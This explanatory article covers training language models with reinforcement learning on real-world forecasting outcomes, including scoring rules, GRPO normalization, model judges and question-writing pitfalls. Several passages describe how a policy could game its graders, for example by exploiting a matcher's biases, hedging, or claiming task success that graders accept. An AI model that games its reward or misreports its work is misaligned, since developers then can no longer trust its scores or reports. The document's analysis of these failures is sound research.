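# Training AI on real-world outcomes that are judged by models: how it works and how it fails

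## How a real-world outcome becomes a training reward

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on what happens in the world. The model forecasts an event or attempts a task, such as finding a product on a live website, and the result determines a number, called the reward, that is used to adjust the model. People are too slow to judge the thousands of outcomes used in a training run, so developers usually have another model do it. What the trained model learns then depends both on the events and on how they are turned into rewards, including the judging model's mistakes.

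### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each possible token, and the model draws the next one at random from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a question or task, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, two rollouts on the same question will differ. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, write that a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the attempts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the weights so that successful strategies become more likely. The policy receives only the score, not a correct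 line of reasoning to imitate.

Most forecasting projects since 2025 compute the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper. Its central idea, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to value each answer relative to the other answers the policy gave to the same prompt. Suppose the policy makes four rollouts on one question and they earn rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful rollout is 0.75 above it and the others are each 0.25 below. The update therefore makes the successful rollout's tokens more likely and, less strongly, makes the others' tokens less likely. The original method also divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation (0.43 here), but many forecasting projects skip this step because it can distort the probabilities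 a model learns to state.

The comparison matters most on hard questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) gives an example in which only one of 32 answers is right. Training then reinforces the right answer 31 times as strongly as it penalizes each wrong one. If all 32 were wrong, the policy would have nothing to compare and would learn nothing from the question.

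The training update also applies to the whole rollout, so when a policy reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, training strengthens the bad reasoning too. This is a modest worry in arithmetic, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, but it can easily produce the right answer to a yes-or-no question about the future.

### Why developers turned to events

Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. A program can compare a number with the answer key, or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with such rule-based checks. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. It called scaling the method to these tasks an open challenge.

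Forecasting falls between the two, in what Levy calls a "gray zone of verifiability". Nobody can check today whether a court will uphold a ruling, but the answer will be known later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-as-Label* that events therefore supply their own labels (the outcomes as recorded for training) when they resolve, without human annotation. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, are a ready source. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Your Own Research* that few other domains offer checkable, dated answers on the scale of the prediction market Polymarket.

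Real-world events also provide a continuing supply of new questions, unlike an archive of exam problems. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 training questions. Such questions no longer require prediction once newer models have been trained on reports of the events, but the same procedure can produce new questions from later news.

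Unlike the answer to a math problem, the outcome of a single event can give the worse forecast a better score. If a die comes up six, a forecaster who was certain of a six scores better than one who correctly gave it a one-in-six chance. The sensible forecast comes out ahead only over many questions.

### One question, from article to reward

Chandak and colleagues give an example of a question produced by their method, about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It comes from a live blog in *The Guardian*, three months after their training questions end, so their policy did not train on it, but the training questions went through the same steps.

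A model reads the article and writes the question, a line of background, the answer and the resolution criteria. These criteria are the rules for what counts as the answer, by when and according to which source. Here they specify an official announcement by Ukraine's parliament, a deadline of 17 July 2025 and the person's full name. The label is Yulia Svyrydenko. A different model then checks that the article supports the answer and that the question is forward-looking and has one definite answer. It also rewrites any phrase that gives the answer away.

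The criteria make the parliament's announcement the authority, but none of these steps checks it. The label comes word for word from the newspaper article, so it depends on the newspaper's account of the event. For a public vote, this probably makes no difference. It would matter more for an event that the press reported late or got wrong.

The policy, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, then receives the question without the answer, along with up to five excerpts from news published at least a month before the resolution date. It reasons, then gives a name and a probability that the name is right. In a group of four rollouts, one might answer "Yuliia Svyrydenko" while the other three name other politicians. The developers use another model to compare each name with the label because a letter-by-letter comparison would treat "Yuliia" and "Yulia", two spellings of the same Ukrainian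 name, as different. If a match earned 1 and a miss 0, the rewards would be 0, 1, 0 and 0, as in the earlier example, and GRPO would strengthen whatever reasoning led to Svyrydenko. The actual reward also depends on the stated probability.

### How developers avoid the wait

A model that had to wait for each parliamentary vote would learn very slowly. Developers avoid the wait by using past events that occurred after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. They can look up the outcomes, which the model's weights don't contain. The forecasting company Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 questions of this kind, with resolutions "known to us but not to the model", as it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

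Training on questions that have already resolved works only if developers know the model's knowledge cutoff. Alibaba published no official cutoff for Qwen3, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the models for it, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The team's training questions resolve between January 2024 and April 2025, so the model's original training data may have covered some of the earlier events. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a safer approach in *AlphaBet*. The model they trained was released on 28 July 2025, and their forecast dates begin on 1 August.

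The text the policy reads must also date from before the outcome. Leakage, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the policy before it answers, can come from a web page updated after the event or even from the choice of forecast dates. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, point out that a question like "Will this happen by June?" closes early only if the event happens. Spacing the simulated forecasts according to when the question closed therefore gives away part of the answer.

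Afifi and colleagues let their policy search the web during training. They screen the results with a list of blocked sites, a date filter and a model, Claude Haiku, that rejects pages that might reveal the outcome. Haiku made no errors on their labeled test cases. But in one published rollout with a simulated date in June 2026, the filter blocks a page whose search excerpt dates from August 2024. The page may have contained newer material, or the filter may have been too strict. An over-strict filter deprives the policy of evidence but does not reveal the outcome.

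Another way to avoid waiting for the outcome is to use a market price instead. Levy took the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket and rewarded the policy for coming close to the current price, which is a much less noisy target than a single yes or no. But the policy learns to agree with traders, so the reward is wrong when they are wrong.

### Earlier methods

The first attempts used outcomes to choose examples for imitation. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues had models write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning and kept the 13,253 that scored better than the human crowd's forecasts without differing too much from them. They then trained GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent. The method needed the crowd's forecasts both to set the score to beat and to limit overconfidence.

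In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models to forecast without using the crowd's forecasts. The models forecast each question twice, and the forecast closer to the outcome counted as the better one. If the event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 4% beat one of 8%. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to train the models to favor the reasoning behind the better forecast in more than 9,000 such pairs.

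Both methods used a fixed set of forecasts. A few months later, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new rollouts as it changes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second experiment, added 100,000 that a model had written. They showed the policy each question only once, because by a second pass it would in effect have learned the outcome.

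By October 2026, the search for evidence had become part of the rollout, so the reward shapes both what the policy looks up and the probability it reports. Ye and colleagues also have the policy forecast each event on several dates, using only the news available by each date. This turns their 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks.

### Where a model sits in the chain

Four jobs along the way can fall to a model.

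| Role | What it decides | Does it read the policy's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | What the policy must forecast, and under which resolution criteria | No |
| Resolver | What happened in the world | Normally not |
| Answer matcher | Whether a free-text answer means the same as the recorded outcome | Yes, the answer |
| Outcome grader | Whether an agent completed its task | Yes, the record of its actions |

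Resolvers, answer matchers and outcome graders are all judges, meaning that their verdicts set or change the reward. Few projects use all of them. In the Ukrainian example, the question writer also supplied the label, so there was no separate resolver. Projects that take their questions from Polymarket usually use the platform's rulings too.

A policy that acts instead of forecasting needs an outcome grader. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks on live websites, where no answer key exists. After each attempt, a judge model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default) classifies the task as a success or failure based on the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the agent's action history. A typical training run uses about 43,200 of these judgments, which cost roughly $545 in total, or a little over a cent each.

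People could not judge that many attempts in time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that careful human labeling of 1,019 agent runs took about 800 hours, with three annotators for each run and senior reviewers for the disputed ones. At that rate, labeling the attempts in one training run of the kind Yang and colleagues describe would take some 34,000 hours of human work. Having one person read each attempt quickly would take far less time, but still far more than a training schedule allows.

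The information a judge can see matters more than which model does the judging. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that reads news from after the forecast date and records whether the event occurred. It never sees a forecast and finishes its work before training begins, so the policy cannot change a label by wording its forecast differently. This protection holds at least as long as the policy only forecasts and does not influence the events or the reports the resolver reads. The resolver may well make errors, and a policy can learn the pattern if they repeatedly go in the same direction, although Turtel and colleagues conclude that the errors add noise without giving the policy anything to exploit.

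A policy has little room to exploit an answer matcher. It could reply "Svyrydenko, or possibly Shmyhal", and if the matcher accepted the hedge, GRPO would reinforce hedging. The outcome grader leaves much more room, because its input includes the agent's own account of what it did.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as graders of recorded computer use. The models relied on the agent's narrative more than on the screenshots. When an agent declared success in a failed run, they accepted the run far more often than they rejected real successes. On a subset of hard cases, even the best grader was right less than 70% of the time. These errors occurred even though the agents were ordinary models that weren't being trained against the graders, and so had not been optimized to fool them.

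A single reward can mix both kinds of judgment. In their 2025 work on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues scored each forecast against an outcome that the policy could not influence. To keep the policy from producing gibberish, they also added a scorer for its text, which deducted points for nonsense and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Because the bonus depends on how the text reads, a policy can raise it without forecasting any better.

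## Scoring a forecast against a recorded outcome

Once the outcome of a question is on record, a formula computes the reward from that outcome and the policy's forecast. For a yes-or-no question, this step needs no judge. The choice of formula matters because some formulas give the highest average reward for stating the probability that the evidence supports, while others give it for exaggerating.

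### The log score and the Brier score

Let p be the probability that the policy states for an event, and let y be the label, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Most forecasting projects use one of two rewards:

- The log score is log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not.
- The Brier reward is −(p − y)², the squared gap between forecast and label with a minus sign in front.

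Papers usually report the squared gap without the minus sign. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Some projects add 1 to the reward to keep it positive, which doesn't affect GRPO because it subtracts the group's average.

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The table shows the average score of four forecasts over many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The last column uses the absolute difference between forecast and label, which is not a proper scoring rule.

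| Stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Plain distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

The honest forecast of 0.7 does best under both proper scores. The best forecast under the plain distance is 1.0, so a policy trained that way would learn to round its probabilities to 0 or 1. Squaring prevents this because it penalizes large misses disproportionately. Raising the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the squared error by 0.08 each time the event happens and increases it by 0.32 each time it doesn't. Since the event happens seven times in ten, the average error goes up.

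Even the honest forecaster averages 0.21 here, because the event is uncertain. A Brier score depends on how unpredictable the questions are as well as how good the forecasts are, so comparing scores across different sets of questions is misleading. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point.

The two proper scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a policy gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the log score is −4.6, and at 0.1% it is −6.9. The squared gap used in the Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 0.998. Mantic reports in its guest post for Thinking Machines that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because it is bounded, unlike the log score.

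Developers can limit the log score, but this can make it improper. Ye and colleagues analyze a version that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. If an event's true chance is 0.05%, a policy scores slightly better by stating zero than by stating the true chance. The flaw affects only very rare events, and their main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no limit.

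### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks the score

A proper score guarantees only that honest forecasts get the highest average reward. The training algorithm still has to preserve that average, and the original version of GRPO does not, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose two rollouts in a group forecast the same event, which has a 70% chance, and one states 0.7 while the other states 0.9. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the 0.9 forecast is 0.04 above the group's average. If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the 0.9 forecast is 0.16 below the average. In expectation, the 0.9 forecast is 0.02 below the group's average (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02), so training correctly favors 0.7.

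The next step is to divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't. The 0.9 forecast then gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training now favors the exaggerated forecast. Before the division, the honest forecast did better because exaggerating gained a little when the event happened and lost much more when it didn't, but the division makes the gain and the loss the same size.

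In larger groups the distortion is less crude but does not go away. For very large groups, Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that training in effect aims for. If half the rollouts give 0.7 and half give 0.9, that target is about 0.90 instead of 0.70. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which the division overvalues confident forecasts even more as the policy becomes more confident.

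They tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. With the division, the simple model they trained gave the lowest available probability for every category with a true rate below 50% and the highest for every category above it. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. In both cases, 75% of forecasts were on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. When they trained a small language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, removing the division cut the calibration error from 0.292 to 0.036, again with almost no change in accuracy.

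Turtel and colleagues found the same thing in their 2025 work on Polymarket questions, where they trained one policy with the division and another without it. The first put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and the second put only 7.9% there. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance, the first policy described the probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning and then answered exactly zero. But the second policy sometimes mixed Chinese and English or produced gibberish, so the team added the text scorer to the reward.

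Ye and colleagues later ran controlled comparisons on questions with more than two possible outcomes. The division steadily worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever was used as the reward. It made the policy overconfident in their runs, though in principle it can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between options.

### Training on a model's labels, testing on people's

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used the log score and left out the division. An automated pipeline supplied both questions and labels. For each example, the team froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated a yes-or-no question about a later event from those articles alone. The resolver was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which training never updated. The team discarded any question that the resolver could not settle with high confidence.

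This produced 5,120 training questions with forecast dates from July 2024 through January 2025, and 500 test questions with later dates. The policy, Qwen3-32B, generated four rollouts for each training question. The team also tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions and decide the outcomes.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own test set | Calibration error, own test set |
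|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Before training, the model was barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Afterward, it beat a model with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped little, so the improvement did not come from averaging out random variation.

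The Metaculus result is stronger evidence than the result on the 500 test questions. Those 500 came from the same pipeline as the training questions, so a policy that had learned how the resolver tends to decide could score well on them without forecasting any better. Learning this would not help on the Metaculus questions, which people resolved, yet the Brier score improved more there, by 0.068 against 0.045. Labels from a model were evidently good enough to teach a skill that transferred to questions resolved by people. But the Metaculus test had only 293 questions, and some of the gain probably came from correcting the original model's poor calibration, which is easier than learning to foresee events.

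Mantic got similar results. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from a similar pipeline, with the Brier score as the reward. It then tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, whose outcomes were judged by people. Metaculus rescales the log score so that always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster who gave every question an 18.8% chance, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

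Mantic had its research agents gather evidence on each question before training began. Without that research and the company's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the model never scored as high as the untrained model did with them.

### Scoring free-text answers

A question such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister needs a different formula, because the policy cannot assign a probability to every possible name. It gives one answer and a probability q that this answer is right. Chandak and colleagues adapt the Brier score as follows:

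- If the answer matches the label, the score is 1 − (q − 1)².
- If it does not match, the score is −q².

An answer with q = 0.8 therefore scores 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong, and an answer with q = 0 scores 0 either way. If the answer has a chance c of being right, its expected score is 2cq − q², which reaches its maximum of c² when q equals c. So this rule also rewards honesty, since the policy gets its highest expected score by giving the most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

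The c² term also makes the reward for guessing very small on hard questions. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with honest confidence scores only 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with q = 0 scores 0 with no risk, so the policy has almost no incentive to look for a good guess.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. A reward for accuracy alone, 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, did not depend on q, so it did not train the policy to calibrate q. The policy's Brier score fell below zero, worse than if it had stated q = 0 every time. The Brier score alone produced good calibration, but about 40% of the answers became "Unknown". Adding the two rewards together cut that share to about 4%. The policy got more questions right than with the Brier score alone, and its Brier score was just as good.

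The sum works because an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. The accuracy part does not depend on q, so the true chance is still the best number to state. In the Ukrainian example, a policy that named Svyrydenko with q = 0.4 would earn 1 for the match plus 0.64 from the Brier formula, or 1.64. A rollout that named someone else would earn −0.04 at q = 0.2 and −0.25 at q = 0.5, so training would discourage the more confident mistake more.

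All of this depends on the answer matcher. During training, the team used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and instructed it to match strictly while allowing for capitalization and common aliases. For evaluation, they used Meta's larger Llama-4-Scout in case the policy had learned to exploit the first matcher's biases. The two matchers agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found them right in at least 95% of cases.

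That is good accuracy, but most answers to such questions are wrong, so the direction of the errors matters. In one of the team's experiments, the untrained policy got 19.3% of free-text questions right. If a matcher misjudged 5% of that policy's answers, and every error was a false acceptance, about a fifth of the answers it accepted would be wrong. If every error was a false rejection, about a quarter of the right answers would get no reward. The true figures are probably well below these extremes, since errors presumably go both ways and 95% is a lower bound.

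The team then trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 free-text questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and named the result OpenForecaster. They tested it on 302 free-text questions from news outlets not used in training. Models wrote these questions and checked the answers, and the researchers filtered them by hand. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size. It also gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, though a few other large models gave even more. The gains depended on carefully filtering the training questions. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training on the unfiltered questions made performance worse.

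OpenForecaster did less well on 449 human-adjudicated Metaculus questions. It beat DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly better. The Metaculus questions also had a different format, and skill carried over poorly between formats, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the free-text results depended on lenient labels. When training sets were the same size, yes-or-no questions barely improved free-text forecasts, and free-text questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus. A mixture of the two gave the best compromise.

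### Training on Polymarket's outcomes

The 2025 work on Polymarket used only yes-or-no questions, which avoided the problem of matching answers. Polymarket's own rulings served as labels for the first 10,000 training questions and the test set, so neither needed a resolver. The policy was a 14-billion-parameter model that read news headlines published before each forecast date and received the Brier reward.

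Turtel and colleagues compared several training algorithms. ReMax did best with 10,000 questions. It compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average, so it never divides by the standard deviation. They then used ReMax to train on the larger set, which includes 100,000 model-written questions, and averaged seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. GRPO without the division scored 0.192.

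The market price at the time of each forecast scored 0.151, far better than any of the models. The trained policy's forecasts still contained some information that the price lacked. In a simulation where it bet one share on every question, the policy made $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Nearly all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The trades were hypothetical, with an assumed cost of one cent each, so the profit is better evidence of the forecasts' quality than of what a trader could earn.

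The basic method has since become routine. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe, trains on 1,024 prediction-market questions with the reward 1 − (p − y)². On 256 later questions, the average reward of one model, GLM-5.3, rose from 0.795 to 0.848. Always answering 50% earns 0.750. The reward did not rise steadily, and after 48 of the 128 training steps it was only 0.806, lower than after 16. Because the test set is small and several questions are often about the same event, swings of this size are weak evidence of a change in skill.

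### Policies that search for their own evidence

In all of these projects, someone else chose what the policy read, so it could learn to weigh the evidence better but not to find more. The 2026 systems that include the search in the rollout are meant to remove this limit.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search and read news before forecasting. They tested it on two benchmarks that include questions with several options. Their Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all the options and can reach 2, so the figures look worse than those above. The score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, whose outcomes come from Polymarket, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would score 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.680 on FutureX.

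The team tested whether the trained model had learned to search or only to forecast. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both collections to several models that could not search. Each of these models forecast better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the evidence better, even though the reward also covered the search.

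Training on fixed evidence may harm a model that later has to search for its own. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method and then let it search. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765.

Afifi and colleagues report that their self-searching policy, a Qwen model trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, beat every frontier model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, effectively tying with the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. The team made the questions hard by keeping only those that the market put between 10% and 90% and by hiding the price from the models. But the market price scored 0.189, so the outcomes were at least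 partly predictable.

Training reduced the policy's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The policy also submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79% before training. The reward helps explain this increase, because failing to submit earned 0.55, while a forecast of 50% earned a guaranteed 0.75. Searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, mostly because the policy repeated fewer searches after getting poor results.

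Both teams trained on events that had already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live environment in which agents search for evidence and receive the Brier reward once the outcomes are known. Its developers trained an agent for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that the agent's forecasts improved.

### Market prices in place of outcomes

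Afifi and colleagues hid the market price because every model that saw it moved its forecasts toward it. Levy instead used the price as the label, so the reward does not depend on the luck of a single outcome. If the true chance and the price are both 70%, a forecast of 70% always scores better than one of 90%, whereas scoring against outcomes would favor it only on average. But if traders wrongly price the same event at 85%, the 90% forecast always scores better, and more training does not correct the error.

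*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes using market prices as intermediate targets as a trade of variance for bias. Prices supply many such targets, but they may reflect thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes.

Levy tested the effect of noise by training a small model on school math problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for coming close to the answer. Another replaced the answer with a random label of 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100, to imitate a real event. A third rewarded only the correct format. The first version reached about 75% accuracy, but the version with random labels averaged about 65%, no better than the roughly 68% from rewarding format alone. In a separate experiment on real resolved questions, the trained models ended up giving 50% as the answer to every question.

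Levy concluded that outcomes were too noisy for training at this scale. But in a note added in October 2026, he says that these experiments used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and that this weakens the outcome-based results. Several teams have since trained successfully on outcomes without that division, usually with more questions. Levy's experiments therefore show that prices are an efficient label without showing that outcomes are a bad one.

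Levy's three small Qwen models improved quickly when trained with prices as labels. He scored them with a version of the log score that uses the price instead of the outcome, where higher is better. They started between −1.7 and −1.0 and finished between about −0.4 and −0.3, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. This score measures agreement with traders and uses neither outcomes nor human verdicts. The largest model did no better than the smallest, so Levy suspects that the short news summaries they read limited them. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had been broken in a way that met the market's criteria, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

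Using prices removes the resolver from training, but the platform's ruling still matters because it determines how traders are paid. If traders expect the ruling to differ from what happened, the price will reflect the expected ruling.

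## Writing questions whose outcomes can be decided

A ruling can differ from what happened even when nobody gets a fact wrong, because the wording of a question may allow two answers. To prevent this, the resolution criteria need to specify in advance the event, the dates, the source, and how to resolve the question if the source has no data. If they leave any of these open, the judge, usually a model in a training run, has to fill the gap after the event.

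### Defining the event and the source

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasting company FutureSearch has models write questions, and includes the instructions. One example in the instructions is whether Putin and Zelenskyy will meet before 2026. The model must define "meeting", because a video call or a handshake at someone else's summit might count. It must also give a time zone and a start date, so that an earlier meeting doesn't count. If the outcome depends on a number, the criteria must make clear whether the threshold is "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".

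When a word is too hard to define, the instructions suggest asking about a narrower event. For example, a question writer can ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether they will go to war. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war". However, the narrower question can miss other acts of war. The answer would still be no if there were only a naval blockade, and a policy trained on the question would learn to forecast missile fire rather than war.

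The criteria don't always need to name a specific source. If the Dalai Lama died, every major newspaper would report it, so "credible reporting" is enough. The instructions contrast this with a question on whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm. These firms might never publish the figure, and if one does, it will probably be well after the deadline.

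### The suit and the missing leaderboard

"Credible reporting" can settle whether someone has died because reporters agree on what a death is. It worked badly in 2025, when Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rule, which did not define a suit. The rule required authentic photographs or video from between 22 May and 30 June and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source.

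On 24 June Zelenskyy went to a NATO event in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several major news outlets called this a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders disagreed because the outfit lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set. Whether the set matched was also debatable, since Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* describes a jacket and trousers that seemed to be made from the same fabric.

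Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on the outcome. They voted three times, each time with more than 92% of the voting power against counting Zelenskyy's outfit as a suit, and the market resolved to "No" on 8 July after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had already treated a similar outfit in May as something other than a suit.

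Although the votes were lopsided, the rule left open whether the clothes themselves or the press's word for them should decide the outcome. It relied on news reports, and reporters choose words partly for brevity. A menswear expert quoted in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market* said he would write "suit" in an article because it was the shortest description, though most people would not recognize the outfit as one.

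Suppose a policy in training correctly predicted the exact outfit and put 90% on yes. The recorded "No" would give it a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible, even though its only mistake was about how token holders define a suit.

The prediction market Kalshi made the opposite mistake in April 2026 by giving a precise date but no source. Its contract "What will be the top AI model this month?" paid out if a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 30 April. Kalshi did not specify in the published rule whose ranking it would use. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that the plausible rankings can disagree on a given day, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose. They barred their automated trading agent from the contract.

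Later versions of the question name the LM Arena leaderboard, which makes the outcome easy to decide. But the question is then about one leaderboard rather than about which model is best, much as the question about the war became a question about the number of missiles.

### Missing data and late reports

A question can be undecidable even if it names a source. FutureSearch hired an expert to check 100 of its questions after their deadlines, and three were undecidable for lack of data. For one, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. For the other two, the sources named in the criteria did not publish the needed figures.

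Better research by the question writer could have prevented the last two. Nobody could have been expected to foresee the shutdown, but the criteria can still provide for it by naming a second source, postponing resolution until the next release, or annulling the question so that nobody is scored on it. Without such a provision, a literal reading can produce a false label. One FutureSearch question was whether US Customs and Border Protection would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. If the agency had published nothing by the deadline, a literal reader would have answered no, and a policy would have been trained as if seizures were low.

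Late reports cause a separate problem, because an event, its measurement and its publication can have different dates. Gu and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether the US president would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April 2026. Many news reports that week covered an order he had signed on 18 April, the day before the window opened. On 22 April the market price still implied a 66% chance of yes. He signed no orders during the window, and the contract resolved to no. A resolver that dated the order by its news coverage would have recorded a yes.

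In another of their cases, the measurement date decided the outcome of a contract on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The government had announced a release of 172 million barrels on 11 March, so traders expected the level to fall. But the official weekly report records stocks at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and the Energy Department awarded the first contracts for the release only on Friday 27 March. The report still showed 415.44 million barrels, just above the threshold. To forecast this correctly, a policy had to account for the reporting schedule as well as the amount of oil in the reserve.

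### Two automated pipelines

Nobody can check such details by hand for tens of thousands of questions, so developers have models write many candidates and reject most of them. To build the OpenForesight training set, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write three candidate questions from each news article and had Meta's Llama-4-Maverick check them.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
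| Article supports one clear answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer no longer appears in the question | 150,500 |
| Answer is not a number | 62,279 |
| Outcome dates from 2024 or later | 52,183 |

About two-thirds of the rejected candidates failed the check against the article or still contained the answer. The team removed the others because it wanted variety, short verbal answers and recent events, so the 7% survival rate understates how well the model wrote questions.

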